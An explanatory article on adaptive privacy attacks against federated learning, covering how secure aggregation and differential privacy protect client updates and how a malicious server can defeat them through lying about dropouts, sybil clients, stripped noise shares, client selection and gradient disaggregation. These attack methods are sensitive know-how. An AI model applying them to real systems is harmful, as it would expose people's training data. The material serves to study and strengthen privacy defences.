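# Adaptive attacks on federated learning protected by differential privacy and secure aggregation

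## How do secure aggregation and differential privacy protect updates in federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many people or organisations, without first collecting the data in one place. The participants, called clients, are devices such as phones or organisations such as hospitals. Each client uses its own data to compute a change to the model, called an update, and sends it to a central server. The server combines the updates into a better model and sends that model back to the clients. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of training methods that combine cryptography with privacy noise, reports that Google trains next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard this way.

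Clients in federated learning keep their data and send only model updates to the server, but these updates can reveal a surprising amount of the data. Engineers therefore add two protections. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. Differential privacy adds random noise to the sum so that no single contribution changes the result by much. Both protections have mathematical proofs, but the proofs rest on conditions that a real system may not meet, and an attacker who knows the defences will look for conditions that the system fails to meet.

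### One training round

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, describe the basic procedure of federated learning. The server starts with a model whose weights are random numbers. In each round it sends the current model to some of the available clients. Each of these clients measures the model's error, called the loss, on a small batch of its own records. It then computes the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss rises as each weight rises, and sends it to the server as its update. The server averages the updates, multiplies the average by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weights to lower the loss. In a common variant, each client takes several training steps on its own and sends the resulting weights instead of a gradient.

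In basic federated learning, the server can inspect each client's update, and for some layers of a neural network it can recover the layer's input by simple division. A neuron in a linear layer receives an input x, a list of numbers, and computes z = w·x + b, where w holds its weights and b is a single number, the bias. Write g for the rate at which the loss changes with z. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is g times x, and the gradient for the bias is g. Anyone who has both gradients can divide the first by the second to get x.

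Suppose the record is the brightness of three pixels, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), and g = −0.4. The update then contains the weight gradient (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20) and the bias gradient −0.4. The server can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover the three pixel values exactly.

The division recovers a record exactly when only one record in the batch activated the neuron. Many networks set a neuron's output to zero whenever z is negative, and a record that leaves the output at zero adds nothing to the neuron's gradient. If a second record, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), also activates the neuron with g = −0.1, the two records' gradients add up to (−0.14, −0.37, −0.23) for the weights and −0.5 for the bias. The division then returns (0.28, 0.74, 0.46), an average of the two records with weight 0.8 on the first and 0.2 on the second.

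A reconstruction attack recovers training records, exactly or approximately, from updates or models. Dividing gradients is the kind that takes the least computation. Another kind, gradient inversion, searches for artificial data whose gradient matches the one the attacker observed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) notes that someone who inspects a user's latest update can sometimes learn individual words the user typed.

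### Hiding each update inside a sum

The server needs only the sum of the updates to take its step, and Bonawitz and colleagues built their protocol on this fact. The clients first turn their updates into whole numbers and do all further arithmetic modulo some number R, so totals wrap around at R as hours do on a clock. Each pair of clients then agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

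In an example with R = 100, three clients have updates that are single numbers: 12, 30 and 7. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 57, clients 1 and 3 share 81, and clients 2 and 3 share 24.

| Client | Update | Mask of 1 and 2 | Mask of 1 and 3 | Mask of 2 and 3 | Number sent (mod 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +57 | +81 | | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | −57 | | +24 | 97 |
| 3 | 7 | | −81 | −24 | 2 |
| Sum | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

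The server adds 50, 97 and 2, gets 149, and reduces it modulo 100 to 49, the true sum. It learns nothing from client 1's 50 alone, because every mask from 0 to 99 was equally likely, so any update could have produced a 50. Without wrapping, an unusually large number would hint at a large update. The modulus R must be bigger than any sum the clients could produce, or the sum would wrap and come out wrong. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses R = 2³², about 4.3 billion.

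Real updates have millions of entries, and sending masks of that length between all pairs of clients would use too much bandwidth. Each pair instead agrees on a short secret seed using Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which lets two parties derive a shared secret from messages that anyone may read. A pseudorandom generator then expands the seed into a mask as long as the update.

Phones often lose their connection, and the masks cancel only if every client sends its update. If client 1 drops out before sending anything, the server gets 97 + 2 = 99, while the true sum of the other two updates is 37, because the masks 57 and 81 have not been cancelled. To prepare for this, each client splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives them to the others. Any t shares rebuild the key, and fewer than t reveal nothing about it. *LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2021) uses a three-client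 example in which two shares are enough, so one curious client cannot rebuild a key alone. When client 1 drops out, clients 2 and 3 send the server their shares of its key. The server recomputes 57 and 81 and adds them to 99 to get 237, which wraps to 37.

This repair creates a new vulnerability. If client 1 was only slow, its message of 50 may arrive after the server has rebuilt its masks. The server can then subtract 57 and 81 from 50, wrap the result and recover the client's update, 12. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this with a second, private mask, which each client generates from a seed that it also splits into shares. If client 1's private mask is 35, its late message is 85, and subtracting 57 and 81 and wrapping gives 47, a random number to anyone who does not know the 35. For each client, the survivors release shares of the key if the client dropped out or shares of the private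 mask's seed if its message arrived, and an honest survivor never releases both.

Bonawitz and colleagues proved that a server that follows this protocol learns nothing about honest clients' updates except their sum, even if it colludes with up to t − 1 clients. The proof assumes that the key agreement, encryption and pseudorandom generator are secure. A second version adds signatures and another round of messages to protect against a server that cheats. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit numbers per update, the protocol needs 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates without protection. The server has the heavier workload because it must rebuild more masks with every client that drops out. In a redesign by So and colleagues, the server rebuilds one combined mask however many clients drop out. With up to 200 clients, this version ran 8.5 to 12.7 times faster than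 the original.

The masks cancel in the sum, however, so the server sees the exact total. It can still learn that someone in the round typed a rare word, but it cannot tell who.

### Limiting what the sum reveals

Differential privacy puts a number on how much one participant can change what an observer sees. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as "add up the updates and add noise". Let D and D′ be two datasets that are the same except that one participant is missing from one of them. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

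Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the participant's presence would not change the probability of any outcome. With ε = 1, it can raise that probability to at most about 2.7 times what it would otherwise be, plus a small amount δ.

Two systems can both have ε = 1 and protect people to very different degrees, because the protection depends on what counts as "one participant". D and D′ differ in one record, such as a text message, under record-level protection, and in everything one client holds under client-level protection. In the taxi-trip example from OpenDP's *The Local Model*, protecting single trips hides whether a particular trip took place but may reveal roughly how many trips a person took. If nobody takes more than ten trips, trip-level protection also needs only a tenth of the noise that person-level protection needs for the same ε.

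Noise can only hide a contribution of limited size, and raw updates have no limit, so clipping comes before adding noise. Clipping shortens any vector longer than a fixed length c, called the clipping norm, without changing its direction. A vector u becomes u · min(1, c/‖u‖), where ‖u‖ is the length of u. With c = 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). For client-level protection, the client clips its whole update. For record-level protection, it must clip each record's gradient separately, which is slow. Capano and colleagues measured a slowdown of up to 200 times for a simple implementation on a three-layer network.

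After clipping, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ·c is added to every coordinate of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that Gaussian noise cannot achieve δ = 0 for any finite ε. This is because very rare outputs, far in the tail, can reveal more than any fixed factor e^ε allows, and δ accounts for these exceptions.

The guarantee for a single Gaussian release can be stated more directly. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) frame privacy as a test in which an attacker sees the output and must decide whether a certain client took part. Guessing whether a client or a single record was included is called a membership inference attack. Its success is measured by the true positive rate, which is how often the attacker answers "present" when the client took part, and the false positive rate, which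 is how often the attacker answers "present" when the client did not.

Suppose the attacker knows every update in the sum except whether the target's is there, and also knows what the target's update would be. The attacker subtracts everyone else's updates. What remains is either pure noise or noise plus the target's update, which has length c at most. Measured along the direction of that update, in units of the noise, the choice is between a bell curve centred on 0 and the same curve centred on μ = c/(σc) = 1/σ. The best strategy is to answer "present" above some threshold, and moving the threshold traces out the curve

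best true positive rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + μ), with μ = 1/σ.

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For a given false-alarm rate, the formula gives the largest share of present clients that any attacker can detect, whatever the attacker's method or computing power. At μ = 0, this share equals the false-alarm rate, so the attacker can do no better than random guessing.

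Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, calculated values from which the following table comes.

| Noise multiplier σ | μ | Best true positive rate at 1% false positives | Best true positive rate at 0.1% false positives | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.3% | 0.14% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.9% | 0.23% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.48% | 2 |
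| 1 | 1 | 9.2% | 1.8% | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 37% | 14% | 10 |

Dong and colleagues judge μ = 0.5 to be reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 basically non-private, since at μ = 3 an attacker can keep both the false positive and false negative rates to 7%. The table shows how loosely ε describes Gaussian noise. On its own, ε = 4.4 would allow a true positive rate of about 81% at a 1% false positive rate, but the actual maximum is 9.2%. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that developers should report μ because a single (ε, δ) pair gives an incomplete and possibly misleading picture.

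The formula covers one release, but training takes many rounds. If the same client takes part in T rounds with the same noise, μ grows by a factor of √T, so 100 rounds at σ = 10 give μ = 1. Choosing clients at random for each round slows this growth because the attacker cannot be sure which rounds the target took part in.

### Who adds the noise?

In the central model, the server adds the noise. For example, with 100 clients, c = 1 and σ = 1, the server computes the exact sum and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. This gives the best achievable accuracy, but the clients must trust the server because it sees the sum without noise.

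In the local model, each client adds enough noise to protect its own update, here with a standard deviation of 1, and need not trust anybody. The variances of independent noise add up, so the total noise from 100 clients has a standard deviation of 10, compared with 1 in the central model. For n clients, the standard deviation is √n times larger. Capano and colleagues cite Google's local system for collecting usage statistics, which missed a signal shared by a million users despite billions of reports.

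Distributed differential privacy aims for the accuracy of the central model without a trusted server. With 100 clients, each adds a noise share with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the shares sum to a standard deviation of 1, the same as in the central model. Secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the sum. A single share gives almost no protection, because an attacker with one client's unmasked update would face noise of 0.1 against a signal of up to 1. That gives μ = 10, and Dong and colleagues already consider μ = 6 nearly worthless. If half the clients left out their shares, the standard deviation of the total noise would fall to 0.71 and μ would rise to 1.41. The loss is gradual, but the privacy proof can include only the clients that actually add their noise.

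### The combined pipeline

Secure aggregation works on whole numbers, but Gaussian noise is continuous, so the two cannot be combined directly. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) presents a complete system that combines them.

1. The client clips its update to length c.
2. It rescales the update, applies a random rotation that spreads large entries evenly over all coordinates, and rounds each coordinate up or down at random. A value of 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 with probability 70%, so the rounding is right on average.
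3. It adds its noise share, which it draws from a version of the Gaussian distribution that lives on whole numbers.
4. It adds its masks, wraps the result modulo R and sends it.
5. The server sums the messages. The masks cancel, and the rounded updates and all the noise shares remain.
6. The server undoes the rotation and the scaling, and updates the model with the noisy sum.

Rounding can lengthen a vector slightly beyond c, so the client repeats the rounding until the length is under a set bound, and the privacy calculation uses this larger bound. A sum of whole-number Gaussians is not exactly a whole-number Gaussian, but Kairouz and colleagues showed that the difference is tiny. For two clients whose noise has variance 3, the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities never exceeds 10⁻¹². In their tests on estimating averages, 16 bits per coordinate were enough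 to nearly match the accuracy of central noise.

Clipping doesn't hide a client's update, but it limits the size of the contribution that the noise must hide. The masks hide each client's update from the server and the other clients, but they don't hide the sum. The combined noise hides any one client's contribution to the sum from the server and, because it stays in the model permanently, from everyone who later receives the model. Other designs combine these protections differently. In *DDP-SA* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026), each client adds noise to its update and then splits it into random-looking pieces for several servers, so that no single server sees an update.

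This protection depends on enough clients adding their noise correctly. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* likewise states that the guarantee holds if each participant does so.

An adaptive attacker knows the full defence, including the protocol, c and σ, and designs the attack around it. This knowledge can bring the attack closer to the curve for the best true positive rate, which a standard attack may fall well short of. The attack cannot exceed that curve, because no calculation on a differentially private output weakens its guarantee. To exceed it, the attacker has to break a condition of the proof, for instance by filling a round with fake clients that add no noise or by exploiting a faulty source of random numbers.

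## Which attackers does the combined guarantee cover?

The same system can give strong protection against one attacker and almost none against another, because attackers differ in what they can see and do. Someone who downloads the finished model sees much less than the company that runs the server, and a server that follows the protocol is less dangerous than one that picks clients to suit an attack.

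### Attackers by capability

The weakest attacker is an outsider who has only the final model. The outsider never sees the masked messages, so protection comes from differential privacy alone.

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees, which is each round's noisy sum and the list of clients that took part. Most of the 22 systems that Capano and colleagues reviewed assume no stronger attacker. A recent example is the voting system in *DP-HYPE* (Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi, 2025), which lets clients jointly choose training settings such as the step size.

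Clients can collude with each other or with the server by pooling what they know, without breaking the protocol. Each client knows its own update and noise share, and can work out the noisy sum by comparing one round's model with the next.

Boenisch and colleagues point out that the server in ordinary federated learning already has three powers that a malicious server can abuse: setting the model's weights, choosing who takes part in each round, and registering new clients. The new clients may be sybils, which are fake clients under the attacker's control. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) considers a "semi-malicious" server that trains the model honestly but manipulates the choice of clients.

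Proofs of security against a malicious server usually guarantee less than the name suggests. *Distributed HDMM* (Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for answering statistical queries on data held by many clients. The paper proves that a malicious server cannot see honest clients' inputs, but it does not prove that the server reports the right answer. It argues that this suits a company collecting statistics from its customers, since the company wants correct results and the customers mainly want privacy.

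Boenisch and colleagues also describe an "occasionally malicious" server, which attacks in only a few rounds and trains normally in the rest, so it still gets a useful model and is harder to catch. They suggest that a few employees could run such an attack without the company's knowledge, because code changes often need approval from only two or three people.

In the table, M is the number of clients in a round, k is the number that collude with the attacker, and t is the number of key shares needed to rebuild a client's secrets in secure aggregation. The last column covers the extra privacy from choosing clients at random and keeping the choice secret.

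| Attacker | Secure aggregation | Noise in each round | Secret random choice of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with the final model | Not needed | Holds if clients add their shares | Holds |
| Honest-but-curious server | Holds | Holds | Fails: the server knows who took part |
| The same server with k colluding clients | Holds if k is below t | Only M − k shares count | Fails |
| Colluding clients without the server | Holds | Only M − k shares count | Holds if they cannot tell who else took part |
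| Server that alters the model | Holds, but one client's update may dominate the sum | Holds | Fails |
| Server that chooses clients or adds sybils | Can fail once k reaches 2t − M | Only honest clients' shares count, perhaps just one | Fails |
| Occasionally malicious server | Can fail in the rounds it attacks | Can fail in the rounds it attacks | Fails |

The noise guarantee survives an altered model because each client clips its update and adds noise on its own device, whatever model it receives. Sedimo and colleagues make the same argument for their system, in which the server sends out a matrix that determines what each client calculates. A malicious server can choose a bad matrix, but the clients work out for themselves how much noise that matrix requires. An altered model can still bring an attack closer to the limit that the noise sets.

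### How many colluders can secure aggregation withstand?

Bonawitz and colleagues proved a limit of t − 1 colluders for a server that follows the rules, but the limit is lower for a server that lies. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a server can unmask a target. The server tells one group of honest clients that the target dropped out, and they release their shares of the target's key. It tells another group that the target's message arrived, and they release their shares of the seed of the target's private mask. The k colluders supply both kinds of share, so each group needs only t − k members.

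The M − k honest clients can form two such groups if M − k ≥ 2(t − k), which simplifies to k ≥ 2t − M. With M = 100 and t = 67, a server that follows the protocol cannot unmask anyone even with 66 colluding clients, but a server that lies can unmask a target with only 34. It then sees the target's update with a single noise share added.

Even when no mask fails, the server can learn the sum of the honest clients' updates, because colluding clients can tell it their own updates and it can subtract them from the total. If a round contains only one honest client, that sum is the client's update. Boenisch and colleagues stress that such an attack doesn't break any cryptography. The security proof assumes that the round has enough honest clients, which clients have no way to check.

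If clients were chosen at random, a round full of colluders would almost never happen. Jiang and colleagues give the example of 100,000 clients, 1,000 of them dishonest. A random round of 100 would contain one dishonest client on average, but a server that chooses the clients itself can fill the round with dishonest ones. The server can also create dishonest clients. Boenisch and colleagues note that Google researchers once put 189 sybil devices into the Gboard training system for an experiment.

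### How much does missing noise cost?

Under distributed differential privacy, only noise that the attacker cannot remove counts toward the privacy guarantee. So in Kairouz and colleagues' privacy theorem, n is the number of trustworthy clients. A developer who sets n to the total number of clients instead will overstate the protection.

A colluder can add its noise share as required and still do damage by telling the server the value, which the server can then subtract. Checking that every client adds noise would therefore not solve the problem.

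Boenisch and colleagues use noise shares with variance σ²c²/(M − 1). Dividing by M − 1 rather than M leaves the full noise level even if one share is missing, for example because a curious client subtracts its own. If h shares remain that the attacker cannot remove, their variances add up to hσ²c²/(M − 1). The target's update has length c at most, so the ratio of signal to noise is

μ = (1/σ) · √((M − 1)/h).

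The clipping norm cancels out. The next table applies this formula to a round with M = 100 and σ = 1, then uses the curve of Dong and colleagues to find the largest share of present clients that any attacker could detect.

| Noise shares that remain | Standard deviation of the noise, in units of c | μ | Best true positive rate at 1% false positives | Best true positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
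|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.005 | 0.99 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 18% | 4.6% |
| 25 | 0.50 | 1.99 | 37% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.15 | 79% | 52% |
| 1 (the target's own) | 0.10 | 9.95 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Losing half the noise shares does fairly little harm, because an attacker who accepts one false alarm in a thousand still misses at least 95% of the clients.

These figures are for one round with Gaussian noise. Like the curve, they assume an attacker who knows everything except whether the target took part. Real attackers usually do worse because they know less.

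They also assume that the attacker is trying to tell whether the target sent a particular update or none. The server already knows which clients took part, so Kairouz and colleagues suggest treating an absent client as one that sent zeros when the server is the attacker. A stricter definition compares the target's update with any other update it could have sent. Two updates of length c can be 2c apart, which doubles μ. Even with all 100 shares present, the attacker's best true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate would then be about 14%.

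By the same arithmetic, a single dishonest round can add as much privacy loss as many honest ones, because the squares of the μ values add up over rounds. Suppose a client takes part in 100 rounds with M = 100 and σ = 10. If every client adds its share of the noise, the whole run has μ of about 1. If the server surrounds the client with sybils in just one of these rounds, that round alone has μ of about 1, as much as the other 99 together, and the total rises to 1.4.

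Jiang and colleagues calculated the privacy loss for a full training run, in which 700 clients trained an image classifier on handwritten characters for 50 rounds, with 70 random clients in each. The plan allowed for ε = 6, but the actual ε reached 11.8 when 40% of the participants left out their noise.

### Accept a weaker guarantee or add more noise?

A designer who expects some clients to collude can leave the noise shares as they are and state the weaker guarantee. With 50 colluders among 100 clients and σ = 1, the stated guarantee would be μ = 1.41 instead of μ = 1.

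The alternative is for every client to add more noise. Capano and colleagues raise the variance of each client's share to σ²c²/(M − k), so that the M − k honest clients add enough noise without the others. If fewer than k clients collude, the model gets more noise than it needs. With 100 clients and no colluders, a design that allows for 50 colluders produces total noise with 1.41 times the necessary standard deviation. A design that allows for 99 amounts to local differential privacy, with ten times the necessary standard deviation.

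When clients lose their connection, their noise is also lost. To cover d dropouts, Capano and colleagues divide by M − (k + d). Allowing for 20 colluders and 10 dropouts among 100 clients gives a divisor of 70, which makes the noise about 20% larger than necessary if every client is honest and stays connected.

Capano and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by training a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with 100 clients in each round. Without differential privacy, federated training reached 92.3% accuracy.

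| Colluders the noise allows for | Accuracy at ε = 1 | Accuracy at ε = 3 | Accuracy at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (noise added once to the sum) | 87.1% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| 50 of 100 | 80.0% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| 99 of 100 | 15.2% | 47.5% | 72.7% |

At ε = 1, protecting against 99 colluders makes the model nearly useless, since guessing would get about 10% of the digits right. Allowing for collusion by half the clients causes a tolerable loss of accuracy, especially at larger ε. Sedimo and colleagues found a similarly mild loss of accuracy for statistical queries with 1,000 clients. When they allowed for up to 30% corrupted clients, the error stayed within a small factor of the central model's, as expected with 20% more noise. In Capano and colleagues' review, most of the systems that add noise to gradients in federated learning make no allowance for collusion.

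Liebenow and colleagues propose the same remedy against clients that refuse to add noise, and argue that a single malicious client matters less as the number of participants grows. This is true if the fraction of malicious clients stays small. But the allowance has to cover the fraction in each round, which can be much higher than the fraction in the population if the server chooses the clients. For example, an allowance for 30% malicious clients would not protect a round in which 99% of the clients are sybils.

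### Why does random sampling help, and when does it stop helping?

Many training methods rely on a random choice of clients for much of their privacy. Suppose each client joins a round with probability q, and the round satisfies ε-differential privacy for those who join. With probability 1 − q the target stays out, and every outcome is exactly as likely as it would be without the target. With probability q the target joins, and an outcome can become at most e^ε times as likely. Averaging the two cases gives a factor of at most

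1 + q(e^ε − 1).

With q = 1% and ε = 1, this factor is 1.017, which corresponds to an ε of only 0.017. This effect is called privacy amplification by sampling.

Sampling helps less when there is less noise. At q = 1%, it reduces an ε of 1 by a factor of almost 60, but an ε of 5 by a factor of less than 6, to 0.91. This probably explains much of the jump from 6 to 11.8 that Jiang and colleagues found. Losing 40% of the noise shares raises μ in each round by only 29%, but it also makes sampling less effective.

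The averaging is valid only for an attacker who doesn't know whether the target joined the round. The server knows, because it sends the model to the chosen clients and receives their messages. For the server, a round that includes the target therefore has the full ε of 1.

Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, with q = 1%, σ = 10 and every client adding its noise. A client joins 10 rounds on average. When each round reveals little, sampling multiplies each round's μ by roughly q, which gives the outsider's value in the table.

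| Attacker | Rounds in which the target takes part | μ for the whole run | Best true positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who doesn't know the sample | about 10, unknown to the attacker | 0.03 | 0.11% |
| Server that knows a random sample | 10, known | 0.32 | 0.28% |
| Server that picks the target every time | 1,000 | 3.2 | 53% |

Knowing the sample makes μ ten times larger, and choosing it makes μ ten times larger again. The server in the last row adds no sybils and removes no noise. A guarantee calculated for the outsider therefore doesn't apply to the server, even an honest-but-curious one, unless the system hides who took part.

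Hiding the names may not be enough either. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026) point out in *Counting on Dummies* that the usual proofs assume the number of participants also stays secret, but a server that adds up messages can count them. If an attacker knows which other clients joined, a count of 101 instead of 100 reveals that the target did too. The paper proposes adding a random number of empty contributions to obscure the count.

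Sampling can still help at the record level. A client that draws a random batch from its own records doesn't tell the server which ones it drew, so the server can't be sure whether a particular record was used. Sampling records this way doesn't improve client-level protection.

Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, consider random sampling impractical on phones even with an honest server, because the server has little control over which devices are available. They instead build on DP-FTRL, a training method that needs no random sampling. It correlates each round's noise with the noise in earlier rounds, so less noise builds up in the model over time.

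A malicious server can exploit this correlation by repeating a round with a different group of clients that includes sybils. It can then work out the noise from an earlier round and subtract it to recover the earlier updates. The clients in the repeated round cannot tell that it is a repeat because they did not take part in the original. DP-FTRL removes the need for a secret sample, but the server must not be able to rerun rounds or fill them with its own clients.

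### What if the attacker has unlimited computing power?

The limit on an attacker's true positive rate holds however much computing power the attacker has, provided that the attacker sees only the noisy output. This covers an outsider with the final model but not the server, which also receives the masked messages. With unlimited computing power, the server could break the key agreement behind the masks, remove them and see each update with only one noise share on it. In the example with 100 clients and σ = 1, μ would rise from about 1 to about 10.

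Against the server, the combined system can therefore offer only computational differential privacy. As Capano and colleagues define it, the guarantee covers every test T that an attacker could run in a realistic time:

Pr[T(M(D)) = 1] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(M(D′)) = 1] + δ + negl(κ).

M(D) is everything the attacker sees when the system runs on dataset D, and D′ is D without the target. T outputs 1 when the attacker concludes that the target is present. κ measures the strength of the cryptography, for instance the length of its keys, and "realistic time" means a running time that grows no faster than some polynomial in κ. The chance of breaking the cryptography is negl(κ), which shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in κ.

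The extra term is typically 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, which is tiny compared with a usual δ of 10⁻⁵. Because of this term, though, a system that relies on such cryptography cannot achieve δ = 0 against the server, whatever kind of noise it uses.

The noise in a published model will protect clients just as well in thirty years, because no future computer can remove it. The masks, however, protect clients only while the key agreement remains hard to break. A server could store the masked messages and remove the masks later, for example with a large quantum computer that could break the common forms of Diffie–Hellman key agreement.

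## Does adding updates together hide them if no noise is added?

Secure aggregation without added noise makes a client's update harder to read but does not guarantee that it stays hidden. Some organisations rely on it anyway because noise makes the model less accurate. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) reports that many companies are reluctant to use differential privacy, especially when only a few of them train together and the noise is spread over few updates. These companies hope that combining the updates will hide each one. An honest-but-curious server can often still pick out an update just by observing the training, and a server that sends out altered models can extract far more.

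### What does the sum still contain?

If each client takes one plain training step, the sum of the updates is equivalent to the gradient of one large batch containing all the clients' records. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) notes that the server can compute this pooled gradient without seeing any single update. An attack that works on the gradient of a large batch therefore works on the sum. For example, dividing gradients still recovers a record exactly if no other record in the round activates the same neuron. This happens less often with 100 clients than with one, but secure aggregation does not prevent it.

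The sum is no longer a scaled gradient when clients take several steps or use different step sizes, but it still depends on every client's data, and so does any result computed from it. In *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), several institutions jointly look for patterns in donors' immune cells. The published patterns tend to fit the donors whose cells were used more closely than they fit other people, so an attacker who has a person's data can measure the fit and guess whether that person was a donor.

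### Can other clients' updates serve as noise?

The sum the server sees is the target's update, x, plus the sum of everyone else's, y. If y varies unpredictably, it may hide x as added noise would. *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) analyses how well y hides x. In its test, the server knows two candidate updates, x and x′, and must decide from a single round's sum which one the target sent.

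They proved that as the number of clients grows, y approaches a Gaussian distribution, provided that the updates are independent and none is too large. Unlike the noise in differential privacy, this Gaussian is correlated. It can be strong in some directions and weak in others, and nobody controls which. Its covariance matrix Σ records how much each entry of y varies and how the entries vary together. The ease of telling the two candidates apart is

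Δ = √((x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′)).

Δ is the distance between the candidates, measured in units of the noise in each direction. It plays the same role as μ in Gaussian differential privacy, so the same curve gives the server's best true positive rate.

Suppose an update has two entries, and the target sent either (0, 0) or (1, 1). The sum of the other clients' updates has a standard deviation of 10 in the first entry and 0.1 in the second, and the two entries vary independently. The candidates are then 0.1 standard deviations apart in the first entry and 10 apart in the second. Δ is √(0.1² + 10²), or about 10, so the server can tell the candidates apart almost perfectly from the second entry, however much the first one varies.

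Large models make this worse. Suppose that an update has d entries with a typical size of at most r, so its length is at most r√d. Two updates of that length pointing in opposite directions are 2r√d apart. The summed updates of n other clients have a variance of at most nr² per entry on average, so in at least one direction their standard deviation is no more than r√n. If the two candidates lie along that direction, then

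Δ ≥ 2√(d/n).

Each additional entry gives the server more evidence about which update the target sent, but the noise increases only when more clients take part. The table applies the bound to several model sizes.

| Entries in the update (d) | Other clients (n) | Δ is at least | Best true positive rate at 1% false positives is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 59 | 3.8 | 93% |
| 210 | 89 | 3.1 | 77% |
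| 7,850 | 89 | 19 | nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 63 | nearly 100% |

Reducing Δ to 0.5, which Dong and colleagues consider reasonably private, would require the number of clients n to be at least 16 times the number of weights d. A model with a million weights would need 16 million clients in every round. Splitting the model into small pieces and aggregating each separately does not help, because the privacy losses from the pieces add up.

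These figures are for the pair of updates that is easiest to tell apart, and real updates might always be much harder to distinguish. Ngo and colleagues therefore tested updates from actual training on two datasets, ADULT (30,162 records) and EMNIST Digits (280,000 images of handwritten digits). The models were small, with 210 and 7,850 weights. In each test, 60, 70 or 90 of 100 clients took part in the first round of training.

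The server simulated 25,000 client updates to estimate the mean and covariance of the noise. It then chose the two updates with the largest Δ from 5,000 simulated updates for ADULT and from 1,000 for EMNIST. In each of 5,000 trials, it used the Gaussian formula to guess which of the two the target had sent.

On ADULT, the false positive and false negative rates could both be as low as 0.5%. Gaussian noise would give the same rates at a Δ of about 5.2. Both rates were even lower on EMNIST, which had a larger model. Having 90 clients instead of 60 helped only slightly.

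The server's error rates give a lower bound on ε. For ADULT, this bound showed that secure aggregation does not satisfy differential privacy with ε = 7, even if δ is 0.1, which is 10,000 times the usual 10⁻⁵. The true ε may be much larger, because 5,000 trials cannot demonstrate an ε above about 7.2 even if the server never makes a mistake. When the clients' digit images differed more in kind, the bound reached the highest value the test could show.

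The test helps the server a lot, since the server knows both candidates, chooses the pair that is easiest to tell apart and can simulate other clients' data. The server's success therefore rules out a strong guarantee for every client, but does not show that a server could reconstruct an unknown update from one sum. On the other hand, the models were tiny and the server saw only one round.

### How can many rounds expose one client?

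A different group of clients usually takes part in each round, so the server gets several sums that include the same clients' updates. Suppose three clients send the updates 12, 30 and 7 every time they take part. The server gets 42 from clients 1 and 2, 37 from clients 2 and 3, and 19 from clients 1 and 3. These sums add up to 98, which counts each update twice, so the total for all three clients is 49. Subtracting 37 leaves client 1's update, 12. The server can recover the other two updates the same way, even though every round used secure aggregation.

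Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Disaggregation*, showed that this can work even if the attacker doesn't know who took part in which round. They write the observations as

G = P · U,

where each row of G is one round's sum and each row of U is one client's update. P is a table of zeros and ones that records who took part. Client 1's column in the example is (1, 0, 1), because it joined the first and third rounds.

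Every column of G is a combination of the columns of P, so the attacker can search for lists of zeros and ones that fit the pattern of the observed sums. This requires more rounds than clients, since otherwise every possible list fits. The search is also very slow for large problems, so Lam and colleagues added device statistics, such as "this phone trained three times in the last ten rounds". Companies collect such counts to check that training does not drain batteries. Once the attacker has P, they can recover the updates with ordinary least squares.

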